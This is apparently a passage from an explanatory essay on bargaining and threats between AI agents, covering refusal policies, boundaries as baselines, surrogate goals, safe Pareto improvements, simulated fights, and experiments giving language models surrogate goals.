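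An offer can sound just like a threat. Suppose Bob's paid work warms the reservoir, and he offers to cut back if Alice gives him the same computing time. As with a threat, she must hand over the computing time or face warmer water. But if she couldn't respond to the offer, he would carry on working anyway, because the work earns him money. Alice would therefore be giving up computing time to improve on the baseline, not to avoid something worse than it.

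### When refusing is the better policy

Once Bob has made his threat, Alice loses 3 by conceding and 10 if she refuses and he empties the tank. Conceding looks better if she thinks he is more than 30 per cent likely to do it. After a refusal he has no direct reason to go ahead, because he would lose 1. But he may have committed himself beforehand, or want a reputation for carrying out threats.

Bob also has to decide whether to threaten Alice at all. If he always carries out his threats and expects her to concede with probability c, a threat is worth 3c − (1 − c) to him, which is positive only if c is above one quarter. If he can predict that she will refuse, he does better not to threaten her, and she loses nothing. Alice could concede one time in five without giving him a reason to threaten her, much as she could sometimes accept an unfair offer without encouraging more of them.

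Refusing doesn't deter threateners that can't predict what Alice will do or that committed to their threats before they knew her policy. Suppose a fraction f of the agents that could threaten her do so regardless of her policy, while the rest threaten her only if they expect her to concede. She loses an average of 10f per agent if she always refuses and 3 per agent if she always concedes, so refusing is better only if f is below 30 per cent.

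Alice's refusals also achieve less if Bob can't tell her apart from other agents. He will threaten all of them as long as more than a quarter concede, so she suffers the consequences of refusing without deterring him. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann adds that a commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents for adopting one. He doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks such commitments might still be valuable.

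### Would different agents recognise the same threats?

A shared idea of a threat could make refusal more effective. Suppose Alice refuses extortion but accepts reasonable offers. Her policy deters Bob only if he knows she will treat his proposal as extortion. If he regards emptying the tank as ordinary waste disposal, he may expect her to pay him not to do it. She refuses, he empties the tank, and both lose because they classified his proposal differently.

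Natural latents might help the agents agree on part of the definition, though Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss threats. Both agents can identify the tank, the water and the damage. The baseline is harder to agree on, because it concerns what Bob would do in a situation that may never arise. If he had often emptied the tank while Alice was offline, any long stretch of the records would reveal the habit, so the habit would be redundant across stretches. If the threat involved a new tank, there would be no such records.

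Bob could also create a false baseline by emptying the tank twice, at a cost of 2, and then offering to stop in return for 3. In the records, this would look like an offer to give up a regular practice, although he started it only to get something for stopping.

Sometimes the baseline is unclear even when nobody manipulates it. In the reservoir's version of Chicken, Bob's best choice depends on Alice's. Whether "pay me or I'll run at full load" is a threat depends on what she would otherwise have done, and each agent can pick the assumption that suits it. Baumann likewise finds it difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

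### Boundaries as a baseline

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes that the boundaries between agents could supply the baseline. By a boundary he means something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a firewall or a national border. He thinks boundaries depend on more than the system's own opinion, which suggests that different observers could recognise the same ones.

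The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both assume a fixed disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail, but that outcome can depend on what happened during the talks. In Critch's example, someone who receives a threat in a business negotiation may call the police instead of going home. A fixed disagreement point makes sense only if each party has a safe place to walk away to. To find one, Critch would look for a physical barrier that protects each party, then for a social convention that does. If neither exists, he would consider whether the parties would have agreed, before they knew their own positions, to respect each other's boundaries.

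By this standard, emptying the tank beside Alice's intake looks like a violation, because it forces Bob's waste into her cooling system. Releasing heat elsewhere in the reservoir is a less clear case, because no barrier divides the water. Alice could argue that any heat from Bob's centre crosses into her territory, while Bob could argue that keeping the water cool for her would be a favour.

The parties are often fighting over the boundaries themselves. Critch himself observes that wars are almost entirely about violations of existing boundaries and where new ones should go. In a reply to his essay, Vladimir Nesov suggested that when one bargain fails, the parties escalate and then bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, which would move the baseline each time.

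An agent can gain a lot by shifting the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, in its favour. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a way of bargaining in which both parties' choices of what to do if talks fail set this point. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units. If both get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives them 5 each. If Bob will empty the tank when talks fail, leaving Alice with −10 and himself with −1, the same rule gives her 0.5 and him 9.5, so he gains 4.5 without opening the tank. Diffractor looks for disagreement points that depend less on threats but treats the problem as open.

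Even if Alice and Bob agree on what extortion is, Bob still gains 3 whenever she gives in. He can admit that he is extorting her and carry on. A shared definition might help a court or a platform decide when to punish him, but if nobody will punish him, Alice needs another way to limit the damage.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats will target that goal instead of anything the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017.

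Suppose Alice's owner makes her care as much about Bob burning 1 unit of his own money as about losing the hot water. Bob can now threaten to burn the money, which would cost him as much as emptying the tank. The table shows the results for Bob and for Alice's owner, who bears the real losses.

| | Owner's loss if the threat is hot water | Owner's loss if the threat is burning money | Bob's payoff from either threat |
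|---|---|---|---|
| Alice concedes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alice refuses and Bob goes ahead | 10 | 0 | −1 |

If Alice concedes 80 per cent of the time, the switch cuts her owner's average loss from 4.4 to 2.4, while Bob still gains 2.2. Bob therefore has no reason to resist the scheme, though he would resist a policy of always refusing. Another advantage, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, is that the owner doesn't have to judge whether Bob is likely to make a threat. But surrogate goals don't stop extortion, since Alice still hands over the computing time as often as before.

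She also has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If she ignored it because burnt money does her owner no harm, Bob would go back to the tank. Even if both threats work equally well, he has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests giving him a small advantage for switching. For example, Alice could respond to a threat to burn 0.95 as she would to a tank threat that costs him 1.

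The surrogate goal must be chosen carefully. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal would hardly affect the agent's ordinary behavior. But Bob might raise the stakes by threatening to make the sphere and also empty the tank. Baumann suggests making larger spheres count as worse, so that Bob can raise the stakes with a larger sphere instead.

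The new threat should also stay about as easy to carry out as the old one, which is difficult when the price of platinum can change. If the new threat becomes easier, extortion becomes more attractive, and if it becomes harder, Bob may return to the original threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a further obstacle, which is that one side may not know how attractive one threat is relative to the other.

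Bob must also believe that Alice has the goal. Once she has it, she has a reason to keep it secret, because revealing it invites threats, so it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it or to build it into an AI system from the start. Yudkowsky objected that an agent that really cared about spheres might protect them with another surrogate goal. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of taking threats about spheres seriously.

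### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted models to respond to both threats in the same way.

The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another used fine-tuning (further training on examples) to make the model respond to burning threats as it had to ordinary ones. A third split the task into three separate conversations, in which the model first decided whether a text contained a burning threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth added special training for the rewriting step.

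Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because a model that detects no burning threat responds as usual. Fine-tuning and the prompt alone sometimes changed the models' behaviour in unrelated situations. Separating the conversations may help because a model with evidence that the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in.

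All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was several years old when the results appeared. The experiment also covers only the target's side, so it doesn't show that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and aim threats at it.

### What makes an improvement safe

Like renegotiation, surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no party worse off whatever the original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the general theory. In its main example, two countries want the same desert. Each decides whether to demand it or yield, and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is always the better choice, so by default both do. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1.

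The countries leave these decisions to representatives whose choices they can't predict. But they can jointly tell the representatives to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. Without armies, a clash is worth 1 to each country. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1, and every other result is unchanged.

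This reasoning assumes that representatives ignore options that are always worse than some other option, and that they make corresponding choices in games with the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can adopt any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium if the default gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. They also prove that deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game.

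The second assumption leaves out the labels on the options. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that labels can matter, as focal points show. A language model might respond differently to "burn the money" and "flood the intake" even when the payoffs are the same. The three-step method is meant to remove this kind of difference.

Insisting on safety can also mean giving up larger gains. Suppose that in another of their games the representatives reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so each player averages 2. Agreeing on a different outcome would give both players 3 for certain. No safe improvement can match this, because changing either (4, 0) or (0, 4) would make one player worse off in that case.

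### Improvements that others can check

Bob may find it hard to prove that his representative has new goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. In one scheme, the players secretly write down moves in a "token game", which has no consequences of its own. They then reveal the moves and take the real actions they had agreed to take for that result.

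Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. Their example is a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each driver may expect the other to swerve, or pretend to expect it, so they can't agree on a fixed outcome that both consider an improvement.

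The second driver also has an option that gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing. The second driver would never choose it without compensation, but payments let the two share the 8. Their token game turns every payoff v into v/2 + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays the same. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, each driver has the same incentive to dare or swerve as before.

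No such token game exists for the reservoir's version of Chicken, even with payments. If both agents hold back, each gets 3, and no other combination has a higher total, so those payoffs can't change. Multiplying an agent's payoffs by one constant and adding another, while keeping the 3 unchanged, lowers either the 4 or the 0 unless it changes nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in almost any game whose total payoff isn't fixed, the players could still find an improvement by selling an outsider a bet on the token game's result.

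### Simulating the fight

Agents can also agree to bargain as they otherwise would but, if the talks fail, to accept the result of a simulated fight instead of having a real one. Suppose Alice and Bob both want control of the reservoir, which is worth 10. They would each lose 4 in a real fight, whoever won, and both think Alice would win 60 per cent of the time. Fighting is worth 2 to Alice and 0 to Bob. A lottery with the same odds is worth 6 to her and 4 to him.

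Making failure less harmful can encourage agents to demand more. Alice would have accepted any share above 2 to avoid a real fight, but with the lottery available she has a reason to reject anything below 6. Both agents therefore have to commit to bargaining as if failure still meant a real fight.

The renegotiating programs described earlier can carry out such an agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent has no reason to avoid renegotiation if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Each program can list a set of acceptable outcomes and adjust the list to the program it meets, so that neither agent has to guess exactly which replacement outcome the other will name.

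If 3 is the only payment Alice can make in the tank example, the efficient outcomes are that Bob takes nothing or that Alice pays. Her worst efficient payoff is therefore −3 and his is 0, and the guarantee is that each gets at least that much. Instead of ending up with −10 for Alice and −1 for Bob, they could agree that Alice will waste 3 units' worth of computing time and Bob will leave the tank closed. Alice then loses no more than if she had paid, and Bob gains nothing from the failed threat.

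DiGiovanni now thinks the program behind this guarantee needs reworking. It offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but he hasn't confirmed that it works formally.

### Why an agent might still decline

Some agents may not want to adopt an improvement, even if it would be safe once everyone had adopted it. DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes three risks: other participants may demand more from an agent that is willing to take part, agents that stay out may do the same, and agents may insist on different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem.

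An agent can guard against tougher participants by joining only if their demands don't depend on whether it joins. But this condition can be too weak. Suppose Bob demands 60 per cent whether or not Alice takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if he had known in advance that she wouldn't. Bob meets the condition, yet he demands more because he expects the scheme to make a clash less harmful. Researchers haven't settled whether agents should also rule this out.

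DiGiovanni and colleagues' results address all three risks, but only under assumptions that may not hold. One is that agents make their commitments simultaneously, whereas an agent might influence others by announcing its own first. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully. Another is that nobody punishes participants, which could fail if outsiders set their demands by a crude test, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

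Each agent must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, because Bob would only have to verify that Alice has the goal. But a surrogate goal may work only if Alice adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers who strictly ban an AI from changing its values could rule out surrogate goals by accident.

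There is little evidence on how well current models reason about these schemes. In DiGiovanni's informal experience, models were mostly poor at it, even with a lot of background material, although they helped with some conceptual tasks. The Center plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or reject an improvement because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

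### What both sides must read alike

Safe Pareto improvements don't require a shared idea of fairness, but the agents must interpret the surrogate or the simulated result the same way. Suppose Bob threatens to lock 1 unit of money in an account that he can't open for ten years. He may count this as burning the money, but if Alice doesn't, she ignores the threat and he goes back to the tank.

A good surrogate is therefore one that both agents can recognise. Anyone can measure the diameter of a platinum sphere, and separate measurements will nearly agree, so its size is close to redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. If Alice's surrogate were a pattern that only her network represents, Bob couldn't target it, however much she cared about it. Neither literature has tested this extension of natural latents.

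The agreement becomes harder to reach with more agents. Suppose several data centres draw water near the tank, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Emptying the tank would threaten them all, while burning money would threaten only Alice, so Bob may prefer to threaten the tank. Baumann proposes a common mapping that gives similar real goals similar surrogate goals. Agents that can't communicate would need a focal point to find the same mapping, and some might gain by not following it.

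Simulated conflict also requires agreement about how the real fight would have gone. Suppose Alice thinks she would win 70 per cent of the time, and Bob thinks he would win 60 per cent. By their own estimates, a real fight is worth 3 to her and 2 to him. Any lottery that gives Alice between a 30 and an 80 per cent chance of winning is at least as good for both. But she wants 80 and he wants 30, so they have to bargain over the odds, even though they mean the same thing by "winning". A detailed simulation could settle the matter only if both trusted its model of the fight. To build that model, they might have to reveal weaknesses that the other could exploit in a real fight.
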